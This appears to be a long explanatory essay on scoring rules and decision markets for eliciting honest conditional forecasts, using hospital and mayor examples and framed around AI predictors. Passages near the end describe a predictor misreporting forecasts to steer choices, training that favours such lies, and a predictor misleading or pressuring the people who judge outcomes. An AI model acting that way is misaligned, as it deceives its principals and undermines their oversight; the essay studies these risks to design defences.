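| 0.2 | 2 | −0.916 | −0.562 | −1.479 |

The lie still leads the hospital to give treatment 2 to almost everyone. But one patient in 100 now gets treatment 1, and the predictor's score for that patient is multiplied by 100. The lie now lowers the predictor's average score per patient by 0.22, whereas before it raised it by 0.13.

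In a later journal article, Chen and colleagues compare the scheme to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting the less likely ones more heavily, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if the whole paper had been marked.

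Chen and colleagues also prove that a scheme for a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the hospital would never give treatment 2 after seeing a certain set of forecasts. Two traders who agree about treatment 1 but disagree about treatment 2 would expect the same reward from any given report, so no reward could make each of them prefer their own honest forecast. A principal with a single predictor can sometimes rule out an action completely, but only after exceptional reports. Each such report has another arbitrarily close to it after which the principal must give every action some chance.

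Chen and Kash describe a scheme for a single predictor that needs no large weights. The hospital gives each treatment with a probability proportional to its reported chance of recovery. If the forecasts are r₁ and r₂, it pays 2(r₁ + r₂) − (r₁² + r₂²) if the patient recovers and −(r₁² + r₂²) otherwise. If the true chances are 50% and 25%, an honest predictor earns 0.3125 on average. If it reports 20% for treatment 1 instead, it earns 0.2225, and the difference of 0.09 is the squared error of the false forecast. The rewards stay small however unpromising a treatment looks. But the hospital has to specify which outcome is good, and it gives treatment 2 to a third of its patients, which lowers the overall chance of recovery from 50% to about 42%.

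### What the weights cost

The general method lets the principal make bad actions as rare as it likes. The table shows the effect in the hospital example, where treatment 2 lowers a patient's chance of recovery by 25 percentage points. The last column gives the average number of patients the hospital must treat to get 75 results for treatment 2, enough to estimate the chance of recovery under that treatment with a standard error of five points.

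| Chance of giving treatment 2 | Weight on its score | Recoveries lost per 10,000 patients | Patients needed for 75 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1,250 | 150 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 250 | 750 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 25 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 75,000 |

The hospital loses about 19 recoveries by the time it has 75 results for treatment 2, whatever chance it picks. Making the random choice rarer spreads this loss over more patients and more time but doesn't reduce it.

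Large weights also make the rewards vary widely. If the hospital gives treatment 2 to one patient in 100, an honest predictor receives a reward of about −0.7 for most patients, −29 when a patient on treatment 2 dies and −139 when one recovers. Lying reduces the reward by an average of 0.22 per patient, and with this much noise the hospital would need roughly 4,000 patients to detect that loss clearly. If it tossed a coin to choose between the treatments, it would need only about 40.

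Rare actions create a financial risk for a principal that pays in money. Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser of a strictly proper decision market has no upper limit on its possible loss if the chance of any action can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose an ordinary prediction market could cost its organiser at most $250. In a decision market, the same bets could cost $25,000 if the organiser takes an action that had a one in 100 chance. With a budget of $5,000, the organiser could not safely give any action less than a one in 20 chance. The expected payment does not depend on these chances, so the organiser does best to put as much probability on its preferred action as its budget allows.

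### Committing to terrible actions

Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. A hospital is unlikely to give a treatment that it has just read will almost certainly kill the patient just because a random draw requires it. Chen and colleagues concede that the threat to act at random may not be credible, but point out that the principal doesn't need to announce its exact probabilities in advance. It can read the forecasts, choose any probabilities that give every action some chance, and calculate the rewards from those. The predictor only has to believe that the principal will do this.

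Exempting the worst-looking actions from the random draw would give the predictor a reason to lie again, because its forecasts determine which actions look worst. If the hospital refuses to give any treatment with a forecast below 5%, the predictor can report 4% for treatment 1, and the hospital will give everyone treatment 2. With no random choice left, the predictor's reward averages −0.562 instead of −1.255. The hospital could cancel this gain by adding a fixed reward for every treatment that stays in the draw, but the predictor would then have a reason to overstate its forecasts for hopeless treatments to keep them in. Boeken and colleagues likewise give an example in which dividing by the action's probability fails to produce honest forecasts because some actions have zero probability of being chosen.

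The most serious weakness of random choice as a safeguard is that principals most need honest forecasts about actions that might be disastrous, and these are the most dangerous actions to test. If a predictor falsely calls a good action disastrous, a cautious principal will refuse to try it, even though trying it is the only way to expose the lie.

The principal must also know the probabilities that it used, and Hudson doubts that human decision makers usually do. A hospital could choose treatments with a random-number generator and record the odds, which would also help it learn the treatments' effects. But the recorded odds are correct only if the staff follow the draw. Suppose the hospital believes that it gives the worse-looking treatment to one patient in 100, but its doctors ignore nine out of ten of these assignments. The weight is still 100, but the true chance is one in 1,000. An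 honest report then averages −0.76 and the original lie −0.66, so lying again scores better. Estimating the true odds from the hospital's records may not fully fix this. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weighted score without bias when the odds are unknown.

### What the training data contain

The argument for weighted scores concerns expected rewards, but developers train AI systems on the rewards that actually occur. Suppose the worse-looking treatment has one chance in 10,000 of being chosen and the training data contain 1,000 cases. There is about a 90% chance that the data include no test of that treatment. Then a model that lies about treatment 1 scores about −0.562 per case and an honest one about −0.693, so training favours the lie. The lie is penalised only in the other 10% of possible runs, where a single case has a weight of 10,000. Developers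 often cap the size of individual updates to keep training stable, which also removes much of that penalty. Hudson points out more generally that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

A model that worked out its expected reward from the rules might still be honest, because lying would lower that reward. But the developers could not tell whether it was honest from a training run that never tested the lie.

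Developers could instead sample bad actions often in simulations or low-stakes tasks, where mistakes do little harm. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) ran similar simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. Several learning agents, each with part of the relevant information, reported probabilities to a decision market that used strictly proper decision scores. The agents learned to make good choices in a task where the best action varied with the circumstances. The simulations show that programs can learn from such scores when someone samples the actions. They don't show whether a model would stay honest when the stakes were high and it could tell that nobody would test the worst-looking actions.

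### Scoring only the error

Instead of weighting the score, a principal can remove the part that gives the predictor a reason to steer the decision. In the average Brier score, −p(1 − p) − (r − p)², the first term makes the predictor prefer treatment 2. If the hospital could penalize only the squared error, (r − p)², an honest predictor would score zero under either treatment and have no reason to prefer one.

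The difficulty is that the hospital doesn't know p. Boeken and colleagues show that it doesn't need to. An estimate of the error from the observed outcomes is enough, provided that the estimate is correct on average. With two similar patients who receive the same treatment and the same forecast, their formula for the Brier score reduces to

(r − y₁) × (r − y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who doesn't. Each bracket averages r − p, and because the two outcomes are independent, the product averages (r − p)². Suppose the predictor reports 20% for treatment 1, whose true chance is 50%, and the hospital gives that treatment to both patients. The penalty is 0.64 if both recover, 0.04 if neither does and −0.16 if one does. These cases have probabilities of a quarter, a quarter and a half, so the average penalty is 0.09, the square of the 30-point error. An honest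 report of 50% averages exactly zero.

With more patients, the hospital compares the forecast with the share who recovered and subtracts a correction for chance variation in that share. Boeken and colleagues prove that the average penalty is zero if the forecasts are correct for every action that has some chance of being taken, and positive otherwise. The result holds for the error term of any strictly proper score. It also holds when the forecast influences the outcome other than through the action, as long as a correct forecast exists. They also give an estimate for continuous outcomes such as survival time.

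Unlike dividing by the chance of the action, this method has the advantage that the hospital doesn't need to know the odds it used. It also works without random choice, but with a weaker guarantee. If the hospital always gives the better-looking treatment, a predictor that reports 50% and 25% expects a penalty of zero, and so does one that reports 20% and 25% and steers the hospital to treatment 2. The predictor neither gains nor loses from the lie, so the hospital may still give the worse treatment. The method meets Chen and Kash's definition of quasi-strict properness, which requires only that honesty never does worse than lying and that errors about actions with some chance of being taken always raise the expected penalty. It fails Hudson's stronger version, which also requires the principal to end up with its preferred action.

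Choosing at random some of the time makes honesty strictly best for both treatments. If one patient in 100 receives the worse-looking treatment, falsely reporting 20% for treatment 1 brings an average penalty of 0.0009. Dividing the Brier score by the probability of the action taken would raise that penalty to 0.09, but would make the rewards much more erratic. Either way, the principal has to take some actions that look bad.

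The estimate also needs at least two results, under the same forecast, for each treatment the hospital uses in a batch. If each of 100 patients has a one-in-100 chance of receiving the rare treatment, there is a 37% probability that exactly one will receive it, and the formula then divides by zero. A hospital can wait for a larger batch, but a government deciding whether to build a particular dam will see only one outcome, which is not enough to separate the predictor's error from bad luck.

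## What can be elicited by paying the predictor for good outcomes?

The hospital could pay the predictor when patients do well, instead of paying for accuracy, which favours treatments with predictable results. Suppose the hospital asks which treatment to give, follows the advice and pays $100 if the patient recovers. If the chance of recovery is 50% under treatment 1 and 25% under treatment 2, the predictor expects $50 for recommending treatment 1 and $25 for recommending treatment 2, so it recommends the better one. Chen and colleagues describe the same arrangement for their energy company, which could offer an expert a percentage of the profit and ask whether to invest in solar or wind. The principal can always follow the advice, so it never has to take a bad action at random.

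If the hospital pays the predictor a fixed share of the benefit, the hospital doesn't learn how good treatment 1 is, because the predictor expects $50 whether it claims a 50% or a 90% chance of recovery. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* works out which payments elicit more information. In their scheme, the predictor recommends an action and forecasts its result, and the principal takes the action and pays according to the forecast and the outcome.

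### Buying shares in the outcome

Let u be the value that the hospital places on the outcome, here 1 for recovery and 0 for death. Let r be the average value that the predictor claims for the treatment it recommends. One simple decision scoring rule pays

r × u − r²/2

If the treatment's true average value is m, the predictor expects r × m − r²/2, which is the same as

m²/2 − (r − m)²/2

The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when r equals m. The first term is larger for better treatments if no treatment has a negative value.

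| Recommended treatment | Claimed chance of recovery | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true chance 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 (true chance 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| 2 (true chance 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 2 (true chance 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 |

With two outcomes, this rule equals half of Othman and Sandholm's, which is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for recovery. This rule also works with any number of outcomes, as long as the hospital can put a value on each.

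Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as sales of shares. Suppose the hospital offers 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the patient recovers. The first costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. A predictor that recommends treatment 1 values each ticket at 50 cents, so it buys 50 of them. They cost $12.75 in total and pay $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25. If the predictor recommends treatment 2 instead, it buys only 25 tickets and expects a profit of $3, so it has a reason to recommend the better treatment. Because the price rises, the predictor stops buying once a ticket costs more than it thinks the ticket is worth, and the hospital can infer from the number bought how likely the predictor thinks recovery is.

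The general formula lets the principal choose any price schedule. If f(r) is the number of shares that the predictor receives for claiming the value r, the reward is

f(r) × (u − r) + F(r)

where F(r) is the area under f from some fixed starting point up to r. The principal can also add a constant. Setting f(r) = r gives the simple rule above, and a constant f gives the fixed share. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, a rule of this kind gives the predictor no reason to lie if and only if f is never negative and never falls as r rises. If f is always positive, only a best action maximises the reward, and if f also rises everywhere, so does only an honest value.

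On the graph from ordinary scoring, F is the curve of honest rewards. It must still bend upwards, as it does when paying for accuracy, but now it must also never slope down, or the predictor would earn more from a worse action. The Brier score's U-shaped curve slopes down between 0 and 50%, so it can't be used here.

Requiring f to be non-negative rules out short-selling, in which the predictor earns more when outcomes are worse. The simple rule breaks this requirement if the hospital counts recovery as 0 and death as −1. The treatments are then worth −0.5 and −0.75, and the average rewards for honest reports are 0.125 and 0.28, so the predictor recommends the treatment that kills more patients. The hospital can avoid this by counting the worst outcome as zero or by using f(r) = eʳ, which is always positive.

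Much the same limits apply when several predictors each hold part of the information, provided that the others' reports don't rule out anything that one of them might believe. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out the awkward consequence that, under a strict decision scoring rule, even a predictor whose information turns out to be useless expects a positive reward. In an ordinary prediction market, by contrast, a trader who agrees with the current forecast expects to earn nothing. If one predictor's laboratory result reverses the choice of treatment and another's changes nothing, but both lead to the same expected recovery rate, both predictors expect the same pay. The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for useful information is to base the pay on how much the principal expected, before hearing the report, to learn from it.

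### Only the best action and its value

With two outcomes, the average value of a treatment determines the forecast, since a value of 0.5 means a 50% chance of recovery. With three or more outcomes, different forecasts can have the same average value. Suppose the hospital values full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.5 and death at 0, and compares three drugs that each have an average value of 0.5.

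| Drug | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death | Honest Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Y | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Z | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.375 |

(The last column uses a version of the Brier score in which a perfect forecast earns 1.) The hospital would like to know which of these patterns to expect. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule never gives the predictor a reason to recommend a worse action, it cannot strictly reward an honest report of anything about the recommended action's outcome except its expected value. Leaving aside some extreme cases, a false forecast earns as much as the true one if it implies the same expected value.

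The reason is that the curve of honest rewards bends. Giving drug Z has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose between X and Y. If the predictor's reward were strictly higher for honest probabilities than for any others, the honest reward for Z would have to be lower than the average of the rewards for X and Y, and therefore lower than at least one of them. If Z then improved very slightly and became the best of the three drugs, the predictor would still earn more by recommending whichever of X and Y had the higher reward. To prevent this, the hospital has to pay the same for all drugs of equal value, which removes the bend and therefore the incentive to get the details right.

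The hospital can therefore learn that a drug is worth 0.5 without learning whether it kills half the patients. The predictor has no reason to lie about this or to find it out. This limit doesn't apply to facts that the decision can't affect. If the hospital is waiting for a blood test, for example, it can also reward an honest forecast of the result and ask for a recommendation for each possible result.

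Chen and colleagues consider principals that may care about more than expected value. They show that a principal can get an honest recommendation from a single expert if and only if its preferences fit a *convex* scale. Such a scale gives every probability distribution a number, with higher numbers for preferred distributions, and never gives a mixture of two distributions more than the average of their numbers. Expected value meets this condition. The condition fails for a hospital with one donor organ and two equally needy patients if the hospital would rather toss a coin than choose either patient outright. No convex scale can rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes, so no payment of this kind will reliably elicit the hospital's preferred choice.

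If the scale is strictly convex, the principal can also get an honest forecast of the recommended action's full range of outcomes. For a hospital with two outcomes, the square of the chance of recovery is such a scale, and it ranks treatments in the same order as the chance itself. With more outcomes, a strictly convex scale describes a principal that likes Z less than at least one of X and Y, even though all three have the same average value. Such a principal might value predictability for its own sake. Chen and colleagues left open whether other preferences would also work. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem shows that maximising expected value doesn't work when there are three or more outcomes.

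### Adding a small reward for accuracy

The theorem depends on the possibility that two actions are almost equally good, as with the slightly improved version of drug Z. Boeken and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the principal knows some minimum difference in expected value between any two of its actions. On a scale where outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, let Δ be a number smaller than this difference. The principal then pays

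u + Δ × (accuracy score)

where the accuracy score is any strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1. Steering the principal to a worse action costs the predictor more than Δ in expected value and can gain it at most Δ in accuracy. The predictor therefore makes sure that the principal takes the best action, and then earns most by giving an honest forecast of the full range of outcomes.

Treatments 1 and 2 differ by 0.25, so the hospital could use a Δ of 0.2. If the accuracy score is one plus the Brier score, the predictor averages 0.65 when it is honest and 0.41 when it steers the hospital to treatment 2, even though treatment 2 is easier to predict.

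Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know the gap when it is considering a high-risk, high-reward action. For example, a surgeon might be sure that an operation would turn out much better or much worse than doing nothing, without knowing which. In most decisions, though, the gap is part of what the principal is asking the predictor. Suppose the hospital uses a Δ of 0.2 to choose between drug X, which always brings partial recovery, and a drug that fully cures 52% of patients and kills the rest. The second drug is worth 0.52 and X is worth 0.50, but the predictor earns an average of 0.70 from X and only 0.67 from the second drug, because X's effects are certain.

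The hospital loses only 0.02 from this mistake, and it can never lose more than Δ from such a mistake, since the predictor never gives up more in outcomes than it could gain in accuracy. A cautious hospital could therefore choose a very small Δ without knowing the gap, but this would also make the reward for accuracy very small. Even with a Δ of 0.2, a forecast for treatment 1 that is wrong by ten points lowers the predictor's reward by only 0.002 on average, while the patient's recovery or death changes it by about 1. Developers who trained a model on this reward would need a great many cases before such errors made a visible difference.

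### Predictors with a stake in the decision

So far the predictor has cared only about its reward, but human advisers often care about the decision too. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if the mayor rents it.

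Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster gets a $50 kickback if she does. She pays the forecaster a flat fee plus $1,000 times the Brier score. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 40% costs the forecaster $10 in expected accuracy pay but brings in the $50 kickback. The forecaster gains by lying whenever the true chance is between about 18% and 40%.

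Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's benefit from the payment. If the mayor deducts $50 whenever she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and only the Brier score influences the report. In the version published in 2012, Boutilier proves that a payment ensures honesty only if it equals a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision taken. The mayor must promise the right deduction for each decision she might make, but she doesn't have to reveal her 40% threshold.

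The forecaster might still refuse to take part, hoping that the mayor would rent the hall anyway. To rule this out, the mayor has to make honest participation worth at least $50, whatever the chance of rain. This can be expensive when interests conflict. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts whose interests are close to the principal's, whose stakes are small, or who can't refuse.

The deduction cancels the kickback exactly only if the mayor knows the kickback's size. Suppose she knows that it is between $30 and $70, and deducts $50. If it is $70, the forecaster still has $20 to gain from the hall, and exaggerates the risk when the true chance is between about 26% and 40%. If it is $30, the deduction is too large, and the forecaster understates the risk when the true chance is between 40% and about 54%. Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each of the expert's possible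 benefits to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the principal consistently uses the same point in each range, such as the middle.

Because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, the mayor has to cut her uncertainty about the kickback to a quarter to halve the largest lie worth telling. She could also reduce the lie by paying more for accuracy. At $10,000 times the Brier score, a leftover gain of $20 justifies a lie of at most 4.5 percentage points. Boutilier also limits the harm to the mayor, since a small lie changes her decision only near the threshold, where she is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. The penalties therefore have to be steep only near such thresholds.

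The mayor can always check the forecast because her choice doesn't affect the weather. A hospital's choice of treatment affects recovery, so the hospital would have to subtract the predictor's stake from a decision scoring rule instead of the Brier score. If the hospital paid the predictor a fixed $1,000 per recovery, an unexplained stake of $20 could change the recommendation only if the treatments' chances of recovery differed by less than two percentage points.

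Boutilier defends the assumption that the predictor's stakes are roughly known by pointing to organisations, where a chief strategy officer will have some idea of what a division head gains from a new research project. Nobody has a comparable way to limit the possible stakes of an AI system that might have acquired unknown goals in training. The bounds show how much harm a stake of a given size could do, but people would have to guess the size for such a system.

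### Do people have to specify their values?

Decision scoring rules require a number for how good the outcome was, but AI predictors were appealing largely because people could train them without supplying one. Hudson objects that if people could write down the right number, they could train an AI system to maximise it and would have little need for a predictor.

A poor measure of outcomes causes harm even if the predictor reports honestly. Suppose a standard treatment keeps 80% of patients alive for 30 days and 70% for a year, while an aggressive one keeps 95% alive for 30 days but only 40% for a year. If the hospital pays the predictor for 30-day survival, it will recommend the aggressive treatment and truthfully report a 95% chance of surviving 30 days.

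Caspar Oesterheld replies that nobody has to write the values down in advance. The principal can wait until an outcome occurs and then decide how good it was. A principal that relies on accuracy scores never has to grade an outcome, but before it acts it has to compare probability distributions, which may mean judging a vast number of hypothetical outcomes. Oesterheld expects people to be better at judging one real outcome. He also worries that if people choose actions by comparing forecasts, the predictor will look for actions whose forecasts appear attractive, whether or not the actions are good.

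Hudson thinks it is safer for people to see the likely consequences and choose for themselves, because they might notice a harm that the measure leaves out. Oesterheld answers that decision scoring rules allow this too. The predictor can give a full forecast for every action, and the principal can then choose an action. The payment can depend on the expected value implied by the forecast for that action and the value the principal later assigns to the outcome.

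This answer works only if the principal pays for the same outcome it uses to choose. Suppose the hospital asks for full forecasts and picks the treatment with the best one-year survival, but still pays for survival at 30 days. Under the simple rule, the predictor can then raise its average reward from 0.32 to 0.45 by falsely claiming that 75% of patients survive a year under the aggressive treatment. Waiting a year and paying for one-year survival removes the incentive for this lie. But the predictor still has no incentive to be accurate about side effects or anything else that the value doesn't capture, so the forecasts are a weak safeguard against a bad measure. Oesterheld has also suggested using separate predictors for the recommendation and the forecast, and paying only the forecaster for accuracy.

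Judging outcomes afterwards also fails if the action affects the judgement. A predictor that earns more when the hospital records a good result has a reason to recommend moving dying patients elsewhere so that the hospital doesn't record their deaths. A more capable system might recommend actions that mislead or pressure the people who assess the results. Paying for accuracy doesn't remove this danger, since a predictor could also raise its Brier score by making the records match its forecast. But that predictor gains nothing from a good record in itself, whereas one paid for good outcomes always gains from making things look better than they are.

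Oesterheld's reply is therefore strongest for decisions like choosing between solar and wind power, where independent people can examine the accounts afterwards. It is much weaker for the actions that most concern AI safety researchers, which are those that could deceive or disempower the people meant to judge them.

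## Can competition between predictors make conditional forecasts honest?

The hospital could hire two predictors and pay each only for being more accurate than the other. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein posted this idea online in 2023, and Hudson published a full version at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. Unlike a decision scoring rule, the scheme doesn't require the hospital to put a value on recovery. The hospital can also give the treatment it prefers every time, without randomizing.

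### Paying for the margin over a rival

Each predictor forecasts the result of every action. The principal takes one action, observes the outcome, and applies an ordinary strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, to each predictor's forecast for that action. Each predictor then receives

its own score − the average score of its rivals

The rewards always add up to zero, so this is called *zero-sum scoring*. Suppose there are two predictors and the hospital uses the Brier score. If p is the true chance of recovery under the treatment the hospital gives, and the predictors reported r₁ and r₂, the first predictor expects to earn

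(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

The term −p(1 − p), which made a single predictor prefer predictable treatments, cancels because it is the same for both predictors. The first predictor can't change r₂, so for any given treatment it does best by reporting p. It also gains nothing from making the outcome more or less predictable, since that changes both predictors' scores equally.

The error estimate from Boeken and colleagues removed the same term by comparing two patients with the same forecast. Zero-sum scoring instead compares two forecasts for the same patient, so it needs only one outcome and would suit the government that can build its dam only once.

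Predictors that don't care which treatment the hospital gives might still mislead it, so the decision rule matters too. Hudson uses an *optimistic* rule, under which the principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. The table applies this rule and the logarithmic score to the two earlier treatments, whose true chances of recovery are 50% and 25%.

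| First predictor's reports (treatments 1, 2) | Second predictor's reports (treatments 1, 2) | Treatment the hospital gives | First predictor's average reward | Second predictor's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | −0.253 | 0.253 |

A predictor working alone raised its score by 0.13 when it reported 20% for treatment 1. With an honest rival, the same lie lowers its score by 0.223, because the hospital believes the rival's 50%, gives treatment 1 and discovers the lie. If both predictors tell the lie, the hospital gives treatment 2 and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.223 by switching to the truth.

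If a cautious hospital always believed the less favourable forecast, it would lose this protection. One predictor could falsely report 20% for treatment 1, and the hospital would give treatment 2 whatever the other predictor said. Because the hospital would never try treatment 1, it would never test the false forecast, and the predictor would lose nothing by lying.

The optimistic rule also has a weakness, shown in the last row of the table. A predictor that exaggerates how well treatment 2 works can get the hospital to give it. The exaggeration lowers the predictor's score, but the patient still receives the worse treatment.

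### Why dishonest reports are unstable

The main theorem is about *equilibria*, sets of reports from which no predictor can gain by changing only its own. Hudson assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If there are at least two predictors, the principal uses the optimistic rule, and scoring is zero-sum, then in every equilibrium the principal takes its truly preferred action and every predictor forecasts that action honestly.

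The proof starts from the fact that every predictor earns zero on average in equilibrium. Any predictor can expect at least zero by reporting honestly, because no rival's forecast can beat the truth on average. Since the rewards add up to zero, none can expect more in equilibrium. If any predictor could expect more than zero by changing its report, the reports are therefore not an equilibrium.

Suppose some forecast makes a treatment look better than the best treatment really is. The hospital then gives a treatment whose benefits at least one predictor has exaggerated. Another predictor can report the truth about that treatment without changing the hospital's choice, because the hospital still believes the exaggeration. The honest report scores better than the exaggerated one and earns more than zero, so no equilibrium can include such an exaggeration.

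Now suppose a predictor understates how good the best action is. Any rival can report the truth about that action, and the hospital will then choose it because nothing else looks better. The rival again earns more than zero. With both kinds of lie ruled out, every predictor must be honest about the best action, and the hospital must take it.

Competition could help in the earlier intensive-care example, where patients had a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single predictor scores best by forecasting 90% without care and slightly more than 90% with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the predictor averages −0.09 on the Brier scale instead of the −0.16 it would average with honest forecasts. A second predictor could forecast 20% with care, which would lead the unit to provide it, and beat the false forecast by about 0.5.

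Predictors may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. The guarantee of at least zero helps because it makes honesty safe for a predictor that knows the truth, whatever it expects its rival to do.

### Averaging the forecasts

A principal may find it hard to ignore the less favourable of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson shows that with two predictors, the principal can instead average the forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. This works for principals whose preference between two prospects doesn't change when both are mixed with the same third prospect, which includes anyone who maximises expected value.

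Under averaging, however, a predictor may have to lie to correct its rival's lie. Suppose the true chances are 50% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 2, and one predictor reports 5% and 40%. If its rival is honest, the averages are 27.5% and 40%, and the hospital gives treatment 2. Both predictors were honest about that treatment, so both earn zero. The rival can profit only by exaggerating treatment 1's chances or understating treatment 2's. If it reports 0% for treatment 2, the average for that treatment falls to 20%, and the hospital gives treatment 1, which exposes the original lie. The theorem still holds, because the first set of reports was not an equilibrium. But under the optimistic rule, an honest report from the rival would have been enough to correct the lie.

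With three predictors, averaging can fail. Suppose the true chances for treatments 1 and 2 are 70% and 60%, and all three predictors report 5% and 60%. Even if one of them changes its reports to 100% and 0%, the averages are about 37% and 40%, so the hospital still gives treatment 2. No predictor can gain by acting alone, so the lie is an equilibrium. Two predictors could expose it by changing their reports together, and Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups of them can coordinate in this way.

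Randomly choosing which predictor to believe also works. In the example with three predictors, a predictor that switched to honest reports would then sometimes get the hospital to give treatment 1 and earn a positive reward. In equilibrium, all the predictors point to the same best action, so the random draw doesn't affect the hospital's choice.

### Forecasts for the other actions

The theorem guarantees an honest forecast only for the action the principal takes. Predictors have no reason to lie about the other actions, and competition limits how inaccurate those forecasts can be. If one predictor's forecast for treatment 2 is inaccurate enough, its rival can claim slightly more than 50% for that treatment, get the hospital to give it, and win even though its own forecast is exaggerated.

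For treatment 2, which gives a true 25% chance of recovery, the logarithmic score keeps equilibrium forecasts between about 8% and 50%. The Brier score allows anything from 0% to 50%, because it penalises false certainty less. The limits are tighter for actions almost as good as the best one. If treatment 2 had a 45% chance of recovery, the Brier score would keep forecasts between 40% and 50%. For a treatment that almost always kills, both scores would allow almost any forecast below 50%.

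Hudson proves that every predictor must be honest about every action if the principal takes an action on which forecasts differ whenever there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. In theory the predictors always agree, so the principal never has to take a bad action. In practice, one predictor might forecast a 1.0% chance of survival and another 1.1% for a treatment that nearly always kills, and the hospital would then have to consider giving it.

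Competition makes limited random choice less fragile. With a single predictor, the hospital couldn't safely exclude treatments that looked terrible, because the predictor could get treatment 1 removed from the draw by reporting 4% for it. With an honest rival and the optimistic rule, treatment 1 stays in the draw, and the liar loses an average of 0.94 on the logarithmic scale whenever the hospital gives that treatment.

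The hospital can therefore restrict the draw to treatments it would be willing to give if it knew the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the odds are then the same as if the principal did know the truth, and the forecasts are honest for every action in the draw. The proof needs three conditions on how the odds respond to forecasts:

- A better forecast for an action never removes that action from the draw.
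- A worse forecast for one action never removes another.
- A changed forecast for an excluded action that leaves it excluded doesn't affect the odds of the rest.

This matters for training other AI systems, because a developer might want to reward a system for proposing good actions but be able to carry out only one of them, and would need forecasts for the rest. Hudson warns that if predictors made those forecasts to influence which action is chosen, the forecasts would train the system to propose actions that are easy to predict. Limited random choice makes honest forecasts strictly best for the actions under serious consideration, and never requires trying a catastrophic action.

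The incentive to report honestly can still be weak. If the hospital gives treatment 2 to one patient in 100, misreporting the forecast for that treatment by ten percentage points worsens a predictor's Brier score by an average of only 0.0001. Dividing the score by the probability that the hospital gives the treatment would restore the full penalty of 0.01, but it would also bring back the large and erratic rewards described earlier.

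### Is zero-sum scoring the only rule that works?

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this for every consistent set of preferences a principal might have. The principal may still add to a predictor's score an amount that depends only on its rivals' reports, since the predictor can't change that amount. Hudson infers that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers would have to build them in.

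The published theorem requires that, whatever action the principal takes, each predictor does strictly best by reporting honestly on that action. The preprint omits this condition, which makes its claim too broad. A principal could change the rewards for a combination of reports that never occurs in equilibrium, and the rule would stop being zero-sum but keep the same equilibria.

The theorem also doesn't rule out schemes outside its framework, such as decision scoring rules, which are not symmetric, and the error estimate from Boeken and colleagues, which needs several results under the same forecast. Zero-sum scoring is the only option that meets the theorem's conditions, but other schemes can also give useful advice.

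### Vague actions and long lists

Conditional forecasts can still influence their own outcomes if the actions are specified too vaguely. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying which dish they would order. A predictor that expects the diner to react by ordering something cheap can influence what they eat by predicting that they won't enjoy their meal. A hospital would have the same problem if it asked about "surgery" and the surgeon chose the operation after reading the forecast.

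Specifying actions in more detail leaves less room for influence, but the number of actions grows quickly. Hudson shows that the principal doesn't have to compare them all. Suppose a hospital has 1,024 combinations of drugs and doses. It divides them into two groups of 512 and, for each group, asks what will happen if it chooses a combination from that group by continuing the same process. It keeps the group with the better forecast, splits it again, and reaches a single combination after ten comparisons. A million combinations would take about twenty comparisons.

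The argument that this preserves honesty starts from the last round and works backwards. In the last round, the hospital compares two single treatments, so the main theorem applies. In the round before, each predictor knows that the hospital will end up with the better treatment from whichever pair it keeps, so the honest forecast for a pair is the forecast for its better treatment. The same reasoning extends back to the first round. Each predictor's average payoff from every later round is zero, so none of them gains by steering the search.

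A shortcut reduces this to one comparison. The hospital asks a separate predictor, rewarded for ordinary accuracy, which treatment the hospital will choose. The competing predictors then forecast the outcome if the hospital gives that treatment and the outcome if it chooses among the others. If the named treatment is the best one, the outcome forecast for it will be better.

Both methods require more of the predictors than a direct comparison does. To forecast what will happen if the hospital picks from a group of 512 treatments, a predictor has to work out which treatment the hospital will eventually prefer. The search saves the hospital effort by shifting that work to the predictors, but a mistake in an early round can eliminate the best treatment.

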